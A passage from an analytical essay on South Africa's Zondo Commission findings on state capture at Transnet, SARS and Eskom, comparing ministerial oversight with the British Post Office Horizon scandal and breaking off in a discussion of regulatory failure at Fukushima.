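The commission found Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's definition of state capture too narrow for South Africa because it covers only payments that shape laws and decrees. Procurement rules did not have to change if the people applying them were willing to break them, so a definition confined to lawmaking would have left out most of the money.

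Capture also did not require total control. The National Treasury is the best example, because the commission wrote of its "attempted capture". Between 2012 and 2017, it found, Zuma and others pressed the Treasury to approve transactions that the country could not afford or that had unacceptable terms. Polity's *Rajesh Gupta must be charged for offering bribe that Mcebisi Jonas refused* (2022) reports that the transactions the Treasury refused included a programme of nuclear power stations, a venture called Denel Asia and an aircraft deal between South African Airways and Airbus. Zuma dismissed the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, on 9 December 2015 and appointed van Rooyen, but markets fell so sharply that within four days he had to bring back Pravin Gordhan, another minister who had resisted. The network could still take billions from a railway company without controlling the Treasury,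 and its offer of a bribe to a deputy minister suggests that its control was incomplete.

The definition's weakness is that the commission fitted it to the events it was investigating. It opens with the words "State capture in the South African context", and nearly every element matches something in the evidence, so it is more useful as a summary of what the commission believed had happened than as a test to apply elsewhere. The difficult part was showing that the events were connected. Twenty officials who take bribes from twenty unrelated contractors could cost a country as much as one network, but that would not be state capture. To show that the events formed a single project, the commission needed evidence that the same people had benefited repeatedly, that appointments had prepared the way for contracts, and that payments from different contractors had reached the same people.

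### Transnet

The Zondo Commission had the most evidence of this kind about Transnet, the state company that runs South Africa's freight railways, ports and fuel pipelines. Barbara Hogan, the minister responsible for Transnet, had resisted Zuma's choice of Siyabonga Gama as chief executive. On 31 October 2010 Zuma dismissed her and appointed Malusi Gigaba. That December the Guptas' newspaper, The New Age, predicted that Brian Molefe would become chief executive, and two months later he did. Transnet then reinstated Gama, whom it had dismissed for misconduct. Iqbal Sharma, a former trade official whom the commission identified as a Gupta associate, joined the board and later chaired a committee with authority over Transnet's largest purchases.

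In 2014 Transnet ordered 1,064 locomotives, which it had estimated would cost R38.6 billion but which ended up costing R54.5 billion. Transnet's executives and advisers attributed the increase to inflation and currency costs that the first estimate had left out, but the commission did not accept this. Some of the orders went to the manufacturer China South Rail, which had agreed to pay around a fifth of the value of several contracts to companies linked to Salim Essa, a business partner of the Guptas. The commission called these payments kickbacks. Former drivers and bodyguards of Transnet executives testified that the executives had left the Guptas' house with bags of cash, which the executives denied.

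Investigators then traced the money. At first the Guptas' methods were crude. In October 2011 the agriculture department of the Free State, one of South Africa's provinces, gave a contract to a company called Nulane without competitive bidding, and the commission concluded that the contract was mainly a way to channel public money to the family. Companies that received money from such contracts sent it to Gupta companies in the United Arab Emirates, where it passed through several accounts before returning to Gupta businesses in South Africa. Foreign suppliers to Transnet could pay Gupta companies in the Emirates directly, as the crane maker Liebherr did. Later the family used chains of shell companies, and the commission identified four such networks inside South Africa between 2013 and 2017, and another that ran through Hong Kong and China.

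All of these steps at Transnet helped the same family, which is much harder to explain innocently than almost any one of them on its own. A president may replace a minister, a newspaper may guess an appointment correctly, a board may set up a committee, a foreign manufacturer may hire a local agent, and large projects often cost more than planned. The bank records deserve the most weight because they do not depend on anybody's memory and they show payments from several contractors passing through overlapping sets of companies. The records are weaker evidence about what individuals knew. A board member who voted to buy the locomotives might have been part of the scheme or might have trusted a misleading memorandum, and the transfers to Dubai would look the same in either case.

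The commission also explained how the family could influence officials without bribing them all. Rajesh Gupta would bring Duduzane Zuma, the president's son, to meetings with people from state companies. Duduzane said little while Gupta talked. Zondo concluded that his presence was meant to remind officials that anyone who refused to cooperate might be reported to the president. In the bargaining model described earlier, this reduces the bribe needed to keep an official silent, because the official now has something to lose by being honest.

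### The revenue service and Bain

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) collects the country's taxes and had an international reputation for competence. Here the commission relied much less on evidence of payments. Both the commission and an earlier inquiry, led in 2018 by the retired judge Robert Nugent, examined how the American consultancy Bain & Company and a new head of the service had reorganised SARS.

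Vittorio Massone, who ran Bain's South African office, met Zuma repeatedly from 2012. Bain also prepared Tom Moyane for the post of SARS commissioner before Zuma appointed him in September 2014, and drafted a plan for his first hundred days. Within months SARS hired Bain to review its structure, at first for a small fee and eventually for about R164 million. Moyane then reorganised SARS based on Bain's advice.

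Around 200 managers lost their positions, and many moved to jobs with no clear duties. SARS broke up the centre that dealt with large companies, along with units that investigated smuggling and the illicit tobacco trade. Experienced investigators left, several after a newspaper claimed they had belonged to a "rogue unit", in stories it later withdrew. Tax collection fell short of its targets in the following years. Nugent called this "a premeditated offensive against SARS", and Zondo concluded that Bain and the president had colluded to capture the agency.

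Bain admitted serious mistakes and repaid its fees with interest, but denied knowingly taking part in state capture. The damage proves little about its intentions, because consultants often recommend reorganisations that turn out badly. But Bain and Moyane were planning to restructure SARS before he worked there and before the firm had studied its problems, and the service was performing well enough that it is hard to see what the restructuring was meant to fix. This is good evidence of a plan to take charge of SARS, but weaker evidence that the purpose was to protect tax evaders, because someone who wanted large consulting fees and a loyal commissioner would have had reason to do much the same.

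Transnet and SARS were therefore captured in different ways. The network wanted Transnet to keep working so that it would go on paying suppliers, whereas anyone with tax to hide stood to gain if SARS stopped working well. An investigator who looked only for inflated contracts would have found Bain's fees but missed most of the harm.

### The sums

The commission estimated that the state had spent around R57 billion on contracts tainted by state capture, more than 97% of it at Transnet and the electricity company Eskom. Transnet accounted for about R41 billion. The Gupta network received at least R15 billion.

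None of these figures measures the public's loss. Transnet received locomotives for some of its money, so the loss on those contracts was smaller than the price. But the R57 billion leaves out the taxes that a weakened SARS did not collect and the damage to the economy from unreliable electricity and trains. Gordhan testified that the full economic cost could be as much as R500 billion. That figure depends on a guess about how the economy would have grown without state capture, so it is much less reliable than the totals investigators compiled from invoices and bank statements.

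### Two offers at one house

Jonas and Mentor each testified that they were at the Gupta family's compound in Saxonwold, a suburb of Johannesburg, when one of the Guptas offered them a ministry. The commission believed Jonas and rejected Mentor's account.

Mentor had chaired the parliamentary committee on state companies. She said two of the brothers drove her to the compound in about October 2010, where she expected to meet Zuma. Ajay Gupta told her that a cabinet reshuffle was coming and that she could be minister of public enterprises if she helped to end South African Airways' flights to India. When she asked how he could offer such a thing, he replied, "We usually do". She said Zuma then came in and seemed neither surprised nor concerned when she told him about the offer.

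She described the house in enough detail for her account to be checked. In December 2018 lawyers, witnesses and experts inspected the compound, and a team from the public works department looked for the features she remembered, including a large pillar, a striking mural, a big window and gilded fittings in the cloakroom. The team found none of them, but said it lacked the expertise to tell whether alterations since 2010 could have removed them.

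Mentor said that Lakela Kaunda, an official in Zuma's office, had telephoned to arrange the meeting. Kaunda denied this, produced her office's records and had her lawyer cross-examine Mentor. In an earlier affidavit, Mentor had sworn that she did not know the caller's name. Zondo found that Kaunda had not made the call, and he was troubled that Mentor would not accept that she might be mistaken. The commission searched airline and parliamentary records for Mentor's trip to Johannesburg and found nothing to support it. Two friends whom she said she had told, or had telephoned that day, could not remember it.

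Other evidence supported Mentor's account. Dennis Bloem, a fellow member of parliament, testified that she had told him about the offer in confidence years before she made it public. Ajay Gupta denied owning a ring like the one she described, but she produced a press photograph of him wearing one. Zuma's office had said he did not remember Mentor at all. Zondo rejected this as false because Zuma and Mentor had worked together for years.

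Zondo concluded that "the incident did not happen". His reasons support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the evidence was not good enough to find that it did. The inspection took place eight years after the alleged meeting. Zondo thought it impossible that two close friends would both have forgotten such a story, which seems too confident, because friends do forget conversations. He also treated Zuma's claimed loss of memory as a sign that the president could not deny having been at the house with Mentor, which is hard to reconcile with his finding that the meeting never took place. But Bloem's evidence also had a problem, because he dated the conversation to around August 2010, two months before Mentor said the offer was made.

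Jonas said Duduzane Zuma took him to the compound on 23 October 2015. One of the brothers told him there that the family had made R6 billion from the state and wanted R8 billion, and that the Treasury was in its way, according to TimesLIVE's *The day I turned down R600 million from the Guptas* (2016). The brother said Jonas could become finance minister if he removed the department's director-general and other senior officials. As Jonas walked to the door, the brother offered him R600 million. Jonas was also offered R600,000 in cash to take with him, according to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022). He refused, and later told the commission that the brother had threatened to kill him, the Mail & Guardian reported.

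Jonas had made a large mistake too. He had identified the brother as Ajay, but the commission established that it was Rajesh. Duduzane Zuma and the Guptas denied that anyone had made an offer, and Duduzane Zuma's lawyers cross-examined Jonas.

The biggest difference between the accounts was that other people could confirm parts of Jonas's. Duduzane Zuma agreed that he had met Jonas at the Guptas' house, as did the businessman Fana Hlongwane, who was also there, so the dispute was only about what was said. Nene testified that Jonas told him of the offer soon afterwards, while Nene was still finance minister. President Jacob Zuma dismissed Nene less than seven weeks after the meeting. If Nene's testimony is right, Jonas did not invent the story in 2016 to fit that dismissal.

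Zondo also found Jonas convincing because the brother had told him that "the old man will do anything we tell him to do", as the Mail & Guardian reported. Zondo had already found that Zuma removed Themba Maseko, the head of the government's communications service, after Maseko resisted the family's demands for state advertising. If the family's behaviour toward Maseko makes Jonas's story more likely, it must also make Mentor's more likely, yet Zondo still did not accept hers. A known pattern can be decisive when the evidence of a particular event is already fairly good, but it cannot replace that evidence.

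Mentor's story would have helped the case against the Guptas, and her claims were among the reasons the commission existed. Zondo's refusal to accept her story makes his other findings more credible, even if he overstated his reasons.

### What the courts have done since

A commission of inquiry in South Africa cannot convict anyone, and the government may reject its recommendations. Zondo decided what was probably true, and he could consider hearsay that a criminal court might exclude. He often recommended only that the authorities investigate someone. The Guptas had left the country and refused to give evidence. Zuma walked out of the hearings in November 2020 and then ignored an order to return. The Constitutional Court sentenced him to 15 months in prison for this in June 2021, which showed that the commission's powers could be enforced, but he still did not return to testify.

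The Nulane contract shows that a commission's finding does not guarantee a conviction. Prosecutors charged Sharma and several others with fraud and money laundering over the contract, but in April 2023 a court in the Free State acquitted them, most of them without having to present a defence. The judge strongly criticised the police investigation. In 2025, almost fourteen years after the department signed the contract, the Supreme Court of Appeal set the acquittals aside because of errors of law and allowed the state to prosecute again.

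Other cases have stalled or collapsed. A court in Dubai refused in 2023 to extradite Atul and Rajesh Gupta. Later that year a South African court struck from its roll a corruption case against Matshela Koko, a former acting chief executive of Eskom, because the prosecution had taken unreasonably long to prepare. Zizi Kodwa resigned as sports minister in 2024 after being charged with taking bribes from a former EOH executive, but prosecutors withdrew the charges within months. Koko and Kodwa denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged Molefe, Gama and two other former Transnet executives over the locomotives in 2025, more than a decade after the order.

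Some of the people named have challenged the findings. Gwede Mantashe, a cabinet minister and the national chairperson of the governing African National Congress, asked the High Court to set aside what the commission wrote about security equipment that Bosasa had installed at his homes. The commission had found that further investigation might well produce a case against him, not that he was corrupt. If nobody carries out the investigation, a finding like that can unfairly leave an innocent politician under suspicion for years or let a guilty one go unpunished.

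The state has had more success recovering money, mostly from companies. The engineering group ABB agreed in 2022 to pay South Africa R2.5 billion over its contracts with Eskom, and the software company SAP agreed to pay R2.2 billion in 2024. In his State of the Nation address that February, President Cyril Ramaphosa said that the state had recovered around R8.6 billion and that courts had frozen another R14 billion. The R8.6 billion was about 15% of the R57 billion. Companies settle because they want to keep trading and can afford to pay, while individuals facing prison have a strong incentive to fight the case and delay it.

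Ramaphosa sent parliament his response to the recommendations in October 2022. Since then, the government has made the prosecuting authority's anti-corruption directorate permanent, made it an offence for companies to fail to prevent bribery, and passed a new procurement law. Parliament's performance, which the commission criticised, has changed less. Zondo's proposal for a separate agency to fight corruption in procurement was still under discussion in 2025.

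### Law enforcement and the Madlanga commission

Prosecutions may be slow partly because the network had weakened the institutions that now have to bring them. In 2015 Zuma removed Mxolisi Nxasana, the national director of public prosecutions, and the commission found that Zuma had improperly interfered with prosecutors' independence. But the Daily Maverick opinion article *Zondo Commission’s missed opportunity on role of law enforcement agencies* (2022) argued that the commission never fully analysed the role of law enforcement agencies or showed concretely how to repair them.

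A second inquiry has taken up part of that work. In July 2025 Nhlanhla Mkhwanazi, the police commissioner of KwaZulu-Natal province, alleged that the police minister, Senzo Mchunu, had shut down a team investigating political murders in order to protect a criminal syndicate with allies in the police, the courts and politics. Mchunu denied it. Ramaphosa put him on leave and appointed a commission under Mbuyiseli Madlanga, a retired judge of the Constitutional Court. The commission began hearings that September and delivered an interim report in December.

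The central allegation, that a minister closed a specialised unit whose work threatened powerful people, resembles what happened at SARS. The alleged beneficiaries are different. They include Vusimuzi Matlala, a businessman with a R360 million contract to provide health services to the police, and have no evident connection to the Guptas. An article in the Mail & Guardian argues that evidence before Madlanga shows that the web of criminality Madonsela described has persisted. If the witnesses are right, the methods have persisted, but that does not mean that the same network survived. It may be more worrying if it did not, because removing the Guptas would then have left ministers with the same power over investigators, which the next person to influence a minister could exploit.

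## Why ministers fail to oversee state-owned enterprises

When a railway, power company or post office is state-owned, a minister usually acts as shareholder on the public's behalf, choosing the directors and receiving their reports. The Zondo Commission concluded that ministers' power over state companies had helped the Gupta family take control of Eskom, South Africa's electricity company. British ministers, by contrast, left the Post Office alone while it prosecuted hundreds of innocent people.

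### The chain of control

Eskom, the state-owned power company, belongs to about 60 million South Africans, few of whom will ever see one of its coal contracts. Voters elect a parliament, which elects a president, who appoints a minister, who appoints a board, which supervises the executives who sign the contracts. Each delegates power to the next, which should report back on how it uses that power.

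| Link | Power that passes down | Information that should come back | How the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters to parliament | Seats | Debates, votes, committee reports | People vote on many issues at once, and coal contracts are rarely among them |
| Parliament to minister | Laws, budgets, the threat of removal | Answers to questions, annual reports | The governing party protects its own minister |
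| Minister to board | Appointments, dismissals, the company's goals | The chair's reports, audited accounts | The minister appoints friends, or believes whatever the board reports |
| Board to executives | Jobs, spending limits, approval of large contracts | Papers that the executives write | Directors see only what the executives show them |
| Executives to contracts | Signatures and payments | Invoices, deliveries, test results | Executives remove the staff who object |

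The people who exercise power over a state-owned enterprise also report on how that power is used, so anyone who misuses it is well placed to hide it. A long reporting chain also loses information even when everyone is honest. If each of five links between the enterprise and voters passes on 80% of the bad news it receives, only about a third reaches voters.

In May 2015 Lynne Brown, the minister then responsible for Eskom, told Parliament that the company paid an average of R230.90 a ton for coal. Members could do little to check this. A year later the newspaper City Press reported that a Gupta company was getting R470 a ton, before transport costs. Reporters can bypass most of the people who pass information from a company to Parliament, which is one reason the public often learns of a scandal from a newspaper before hearing about it from a minister.

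### Choosing the board

Eskom's founding document gave the minister of public enterprises the exclusive power to appoint its directors, according to the Zondo Commission's *The Capture of Eskom*. Malusi Gigaba held that post from 2010 to 2014. His estranged wife testified that he told her Ajay Gupta had threatened him, saying that the Gupta family had made him minister of public enterprises and could send him back to his old job at home affairs. Gigaba denied telling her this. After the election of May 2014, President Zuma moved him back to home affairs.

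Zondo believed her, mainly because the Guptas had made similar boasts to Themba Maseko and Mcebisi Jonas. He concluded that the family had probably influenced the decisions to move Gigaba and to replace him with Brown. The evidence for this is much weaker than the bank records from Transnet. The threat reached the commission third-hand, from a witness who had fallen out with her husband, and presidents often move ministers after an election. The finding about Brown's appointment rests partly on the assumption that a family able to remove one minister would also have chosen the next.

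The evidence about what Brown did in office is stronger. On 10 December 2014 the cabinet approved eleven non-executive directors for Eskom, nine of them new. One was married to a cousin of Salim Essa, the Guptas' business partner, and another to one of Essa's business associates. Mark Pamensky admitted he was close to the Guptas. Ben Ngubane, who soon became chair, was a director of an oil and gas company where Essa had also been a director. Romeo Kumalo, who ran the mobile operator Vodacom's business outside South Africa, had been in contact with Rajesh Gupta 58 times and with Essa 80 times in about three years. Kumalo said he and Gupta had discussed advertising and possible investments, never Eskom.

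Simphiwe Makhathini, the official in charge of energy at Brown's department, had warned that the proposed directors lacked the skills for Eskom's challenges. The department kept a database of suitable candidates, but the new directors were not in it. Brown had advertised the posts in newspapers instead, and several directors said they had applied after seeing the advertisement.

Brown told the commission that she had wanted to open up the process and that this had unintended consequences for her. Advertising openly is normally good practice, and seven of the eleven names had appeared in a memorandum from her department's head of legal affairs. But in an earlier affidavit she had given the impression that she simply followed the department's standard procedure. Phone records also showed several calls between her and Essa from November 2014 to March 2015. The records do not show what they discussed,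 but a minister choosing a board had little obvious reason to be in regular contact with a part-owner of a coal supplier.

Zondo rejected what he called Brown's "posture of innocence" and found that she was part of a scheme to capture Eskom. Daily Maverick (2022) reported that she has denied any wrongdoing. She had no comment when TimesLIVE put extracts from the findings to her (*Lynne Brown*, 2022). A minister who helps to install a captured board may still be deceived by it. In 2017, Brown said that Eskom had caused her to mislead Parliament about payments to Trillian, a consultancy linked to Essa.

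### Four suspensions in a day

Three months after taking office, Eskom's new board suspended the chief executive, Tshediso Matona; the finance director, Tsholofelo Molefe; the head of capital projects, Dan Marokane; and the head of technology and commercial operations, Matshela Koko. The official reason was that they had to be out of the way during an inquiry into the company's problems. This was somewhat plausible, since the company had many problems, including repeated blackouts.

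The speed of the suspensions is harder to explain. Brown addressed the board on 11 March 2015, and by the end of that working day it had suspended all four executives. Zuma had already attended a meeting about the plan at his official residence. According to Corruption Watch's account of the findings, Brown appeared to be following Essa's directions on whom to suspend and who should replace them. Brian Molefe then came from Transnet to run Eskom, followed by Anoj Singh, Transnet's finance chief. Essa had told a businessman, Henk Bester, in 2014 that Molefe would be Eskom's next chief executive.

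Eskom reinstated only one of the four, Koko. The commission found that his suspension was a ruse and that he had spent the day before it with Essa, choosing people to act in the posts about to fall vacant. Koko denies wrongdoing. The other three left with payments totalling around R18 million, and Marokane returned in 2024 as chief executive.

In the Zondo Commission's *The Capture of Eskom*, Zondo wrote that some directors must have known they were helping the Guptas, while others may only have been doing what Zuma and Brown wanted. He held that all except Norman Baloyi had breached their duty to the company. The difference between these two groups matters to prosecutors, but it made no difference to the vote. A network that controls some directors doesn't need to bribe a majority, because it can rely on others who want to please the minister.

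### The coal mine

From about 2011, the Guptas tried to sell coal to Eskom through a company called Tegeta, in which Zuma's son Duduzane had an indirect stake of about 13%. Eskom's coal buyers were wary at first. In March 2014 Zola Tsotsi, the chair of Eskom's board, summoned them at short notice, berated them for 20 minutes for frustrating small mining companies and left without hearing a reply. Johann Bester, who managed coal buying, later heard from a colleague that Tsotsi's real complaint was the slow progress on Tegeta's contract.

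Eskom signed that contract on 10 March 2015, the day before the suspensions. It was worth R3.7 billion over ten years and covered coal from Tegeta's Brakfontein mine. When tests later raised doubts about the coal's quality, Koko suspended deliveries, but he also suspended the scientist Mark van der Riet and his team, who had been investigating it. Deliveries soon resumed. If laboratory staff learn that they can lose their jobs over a failed test, that harms a company much more than a few bad coal contracts.

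Tegeta then agreed to buy a larger mine, Optimum, from the commodities company Glencore for R2.15 billion. On 11 April 2016 Tegeta told the lenders that it was R600 million short. That day Eskom held an urgent meeting about a R659 million payment to Tegeta, according to Engineering News' *Sole purpose of Eskom contract was to fund Tegeta*, which reported the Public Protector's findings. Eskom's executives described the money as an advance payment for coal.

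Buyers do sometimes pay a mine in advance, for example to help it buy equipment, but a cash-flow analysis showed that this money went towards buying the mine's owner. The Zondo Commission called its description as a prepayment a sham. Eskom had also provided a R1.68 billion guarantee, which helped persuade the lenders that Tegeta could pay. Eskom, a public company, was therefore helping the Guptas buy a mine that would then sell it coal.

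Optimum was losing money on an old contract to supply Eskom's Hendrina power station at R174 a ton. City Press reported that Tegeta was delivering about 315,000 of the 458,000 tons a month that the contract required. Tegeta was also selling coal to another Eskom power station, Arnot, at R470 a ton before transport. If all the missing coal went to Arnot, Eskom was paying about R42 million a month extra for coal it was already entitled to buy at R174 a ton. Eskom denied doing the Guptas special favours and pointed out that another supplier had also received extra work at Arnot, though that supplier said it charged less.

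Eskom spent a total of R14.7 billion on contracts tainted by state capture, according to the Parliamentary Research Unit's *Special Bulletin* (2022), which summarizes the commission's findings for members of Parliament.

### Why three posts were enough

The Zondo Commission concluded in *The Public Funds Diverted to the Gupta Enterprise through State Capture* that the Guptas captured state companies largely through their chairs, chief executives and finance chiefs. The family did not need to win over most of Eskom's more than 48,000 employees, and could not have done so.

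The chief executive, finance chief and chair of a state-owned enterprise are meant to check one another. The chief executive proposes a large contract and can promote or remove the managers who assess it. The finance chief confirms that the company can afford it, releases the money and answers the auditors' questions. The chair decides what the board discusses and speaks to the minister on its behalf. Suppose each of them would approve a bad payment half the time. If they judge independently, one bad payment in eight gets past all three. If somebody has chosen all three because they will approve bad payments, every one gets through, and the paperwork looks much the same as it would if they had judged independently.

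The chair, chief executive and finance chief also control most of what outsiders hear. An honest finance chief can warn the chair about a dishonest chief executive, and an honest chair can warn the minister. When all three collude, a worried engineer has to bypass everyone with authority in the company, and in this case the minister didn't help either.

Junior staff can still obstruct such a group. In 2017 Singh signed terms for a loan from Huarong Energy Africa, which wanted a fee of about $22 million before Eskom received any money. Eskom's treasurer resisted strongly, and Eskom never paid the invoice. But staff cannot be the main defence, because the executives can suspend them, as Koko had suspended van der Riet.

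### Why Parliament did not act

South Africa's parliament could summon ministers and directors, demand documents and hold inquiries. Newspapers were reporting on the Guptas' influence by 2011, but parliament's committee on public enterprises did little about it for six years. Daily Maverick (2023) reported Zondo's conclusion that parliament had contributed to state capture by failing to hold the executive, and Zuma in particular, to account.

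Party discipline explains much of this. The African National Congress (ANC) won 249 of the 400 seats in 2014, so it had a majority on every committee. Members owe their seats to their place on a party list, and a member who leaves the party or is expelled loses the seat. An ANC member who pursued Brown would have risked her career to embarrass a government led by the head of her own party. Vytjie Mentor, whom the ANC replaced as chair of the public enterprises committee in 2010, believed she had lost the post for offending Zuma. Her evidence was unreliable on other matters, but members did not need proof that she was right to conclude that offending him was risky.

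In March 2016 Jonas announced that the Guptas had offered him the finance ministry. Natasha Mazzone, of the opposition Democratic Alliance, asked the committee to investigate the family's influence over state companies, and its ANC members refused. Later that year the ANC also voted down an opposition motion for a special committee, arguing that the police and the Public Protector were the right bodies to investigate. That was reasonable for crimes, but Parliament had to decide whether the minister and the board should keep their jobs, which did not require a conviction. Eskom approved the payment to Tegeta within a month of Mazzone's request. If the committee had already been questioning the directors, it might not have stopped the payment, but the directors would have had to explain it much sooner.

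Parliament changed course in May 2017, when Eskom's board took back Molefe, who had resigned after the Public Protector's report. There was a public outcry, and the committee agreed to hold an inquiry. Shortly afterwards journalists began publishing a huge cache of leaked emails from the Guptas' businesses, and in June Parliament asked four committees to investigate. The Eskom inquiry held televised hearings and produced evidence that the Zondo Commission later used.

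By then the evidence had become more embarrassing, and the ANC was divided over who would succeed Zuma as party leader that December, so members who questioned the Guptas now had powerful allies. The committee had gained no new legal powers, which suggests that it had earlier lacked the will to act much more than the means.

Oversight remained unreliable after Zuma left office. In October 2023 Daily Maverick reported that the committee had apparently not summoned Eskom, the arms maker Denel or the diamond company Alexkor when they missed the legal deadline for their annual reports. Zondo had proposed a permanent commission against state capture that would also monitor Parliament's oversight. Voters did more to loosen party control in 2024, when the ANC lost its majority and could no longer block an inquiry alone. But its coalition partners may want to protect their own ministers.

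### The British Post Office

The British Post Office is also a state-owned company, but the ministers responsible for it were not serving a business family like the Guptas. From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu, in thousands of branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Faults in Horizon could make it appear that money was missing. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters repay these sums and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, around 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself.

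The government owned the Post Office and set its broad aims, but ministers had a policy of staying at "arm's length" and left it to run its own business. In May 2010 Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster who led a campaign for the victims, asked to meet the new minister, Ed Davey. Davey replied that he did not believe a meeting "would serve any useful purpose". He met Bates that October, but accepted the Post Office's assurance that Horizon was reliable. He later told a public inquiry that the company had lied to him.

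Officials who drafted ministers' replies to complaints about the Post Office generally asked the Post Office for the facts, so its own managers were in effect judging the complaints. Keeping ministers at arm's length made sense for decisions about opening hours or parcel prices, but much less for criminal prosecutions, because it meant trusting a company to bring cases that could send people to prison.

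The government had a representative on the Post Office's board from 2012, but this was not enough to keep ministers informed. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the company that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to disclose faults he knew about, which put past convictions in doubt. Former directors testified that they never saw this advice. A government representative gets the same papers as the other directors, so executives can keep a document from the government by keeping it from the board.

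Sub-postmaster Alan Bates and more than 500 others sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court found serious faults in the company's Horizon accounting software. The claimants had to get the company's records through the court because ministers, who owned the company on the public's behalf, had not pressed it hard enough for answers.

A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published its first volume in July 2025, on the harm to the sub-postmasters and their compensation. It left the causes, including ministers' role, to a second volume. The testimony and documents from the hearings support the fairly modest conclusion that several ministers asked questions, received false or incomplete answers from the Post Office, and had nobody independent to check those answers. Fujitsu had an interest in defending its product, but there is no good evidence that it or anyone else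 arranged for ministers to be so trusting. The Post Office's managers wanted to protect its reputation and ministers wanted it to need less subsidy, so hundreds of innocent people could go on being disbelieved without anyone corrupting a minister.

### Who should choose the board

According to Corruption Watch, Zondo proposed in his report on Denel that a body free of political influence, and not bound by the executive's decisions, should appoint the boards and chief executives of state companies. His final, amended proposal was for a standing committee, created by law, that would hold public hearings on nominees for director, chief executive, finance chief or procurement chief. The committee would check their qualifications and reputation, and investigate complaints about them once they were in office.

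Such a committee would probably have kept some of Eskom's directors off the board. It could have asked the wife of Essa's cousin, who had never sat on a board, why she was suited to help oversee Africa's largest electricity company. But other Eskom leaders were well qualified. Ngubane was a former minister and ambassador, Kumalo ran a large business, and Molefe had led Transnet. The commission needed phone records and years of investigation to establish some of the ties between Eskom's leaders and the Guptas. A hearing is much better at stopping candidates who are unqualified or have obvious conflicts than capable people who are willing to lie.

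The government responded cautiously, pointing to an existing guide on board appointments and saying it would consider how to improve it, according to People's Assembly, a website that monitors Parliament. A guide is a weak remedy, because Brown had a database and an official's warning and went ahead anyway. President Ramaphosa had told the commission of "massive system failures" in board appointments, but he defended the ANC's practice of recommending its own members for public posts, according to Engineering News' *Laxity in appointment of SoE boards leaves open the potential for abuse*. Zondo considered that practice unlawful, but in 2024 the High Court dismissed the Democratic Alliance's attempt to have it declared unconstitutional.

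Ramaphosa had also set up a council in 2020 to advise on state companies. *Zondo-related reforms* (2025), a progress tracker from the business association Business Leadership South Africa, found little evidence that the council was independent.

The National State Enterprises Bill would go further by moving important state companies into a single holding company. The holding company would be their shareholder, so individual ministers would no longer appoint their boards. The government introduced the bill in early 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament's term ended that May, and it had not become law by the end of 2025. After the election, Ramaphosa abolished the Department of Public Enterprises and gave its companies to the ministers for their industries. Eskom now answers to the minister for electricity, who also makes the policy it has to follow.

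A holding company could employ specialists who understand accounts and contracts better than a minister's staff do. But it would also put several valuable companies under one board. The Guptas had to influence appointments at Transnet, Eskom and Denel separately, whereas a future network might only have to capture the holding company. The bill gave the president the leading role as the holding company's shareholder, which would have offered little protection under Zuma.

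The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises, revised in 2024, recommend that governments set clear goals for these companies, choose directors openly and on merit, stay out of daily management, and let boards appoint and dismiss the chief executive. They also favour a central ownership body over scattered ministries. This advice is sensible, but Britain already had a central ownership body with a seat on the Post Office's board, and it did not help the sub-postmasters. Giving Eskom's board power over the chief executive would not have protected the company either, because the minister had chosen the board.

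All these reforms also face a democratic objection. People who dislike what Eskom charges, or how much coal it burns, can vote against the government but not against an appointments committee or a holding company. If ministers cannot choose the directors, they can reasonably refuse to take the blame when the directors do badly, which leaves voters with nobody to punish. Ministers' distance from the Post Office, for example, gave them an excuse for not helping people it was ruining.

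Political control also allowed South Africa's government to replace Eskom's captured board with a largely new one in January 2018, weeks after Ramaphosa became leader of the ANC. If the Guptas' allies had sat on an independent appointments committee with secure terms, removing them might have taken years.

This is a good argument for letting ministers set a company's goals and dismiss its directors, but a much weaker one for letting them appoint whomever they like. Voters who want cheaper electricity have not thereby endorsed directors with family ties to a coal supplier. A minister could choose from a shortlist drawn up by an independent committee after public hearings. Directors could also serve staggered three-year terms, so that only about four of eleven seats came up each year. Brown filled nine seats with new people in one day. Under staggered terms, she would have needed about two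 years to fill a majority, unless she dismissed directors early, which she would have had to defend in public.

Ed Davey would not have learned from any of this that Horizon was faulty. A minister who is willing to act also needs information from outside the company, such as an outside engineer's report or a regular independent review of complaints. Otherwise a well-chosen board and a conscientious minister may both repeat what the executives have told them.

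## What inquiries found about nuclear, offshore drilling and aircraft regulators

British ministers employed nobody who could examine the Post Office's Horizon software for them. Governments create safety regulators to have that kind of independent knowledge, and give them the power to stop a reactor, drilling rig or aircraft from operating. These regulators failed before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. After each disaster, investigators had to consider whether the industry had captured its regulator.

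### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan's coast sent a tsunami about 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water cut off the plant's electricity, the cooling failed and three reactors melted down. TEPCO's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote the safety guidelines.

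Four inquiries followed. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of their reports, those who set up each inquiry suspected the others would be biased. TEPCO investigated itself, the cabinet appointed a panel, and a private foundation ran its own study. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a law creating an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist. The commission could demand documents and ask the Diet to use its constitutional powers against anyone who refused. It interviewed more than 1,100 people in about six months and held its main hearings in public.

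The inquiry's best evidence concerned decisions made long before the accident. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside power and its backup generators. It told the operators that they didn't need to because a blackout was so unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification. Bosasa had drafted the conditions for its own tender in much the same way, but it had paid to do so, and the Japanese companies did not have to.

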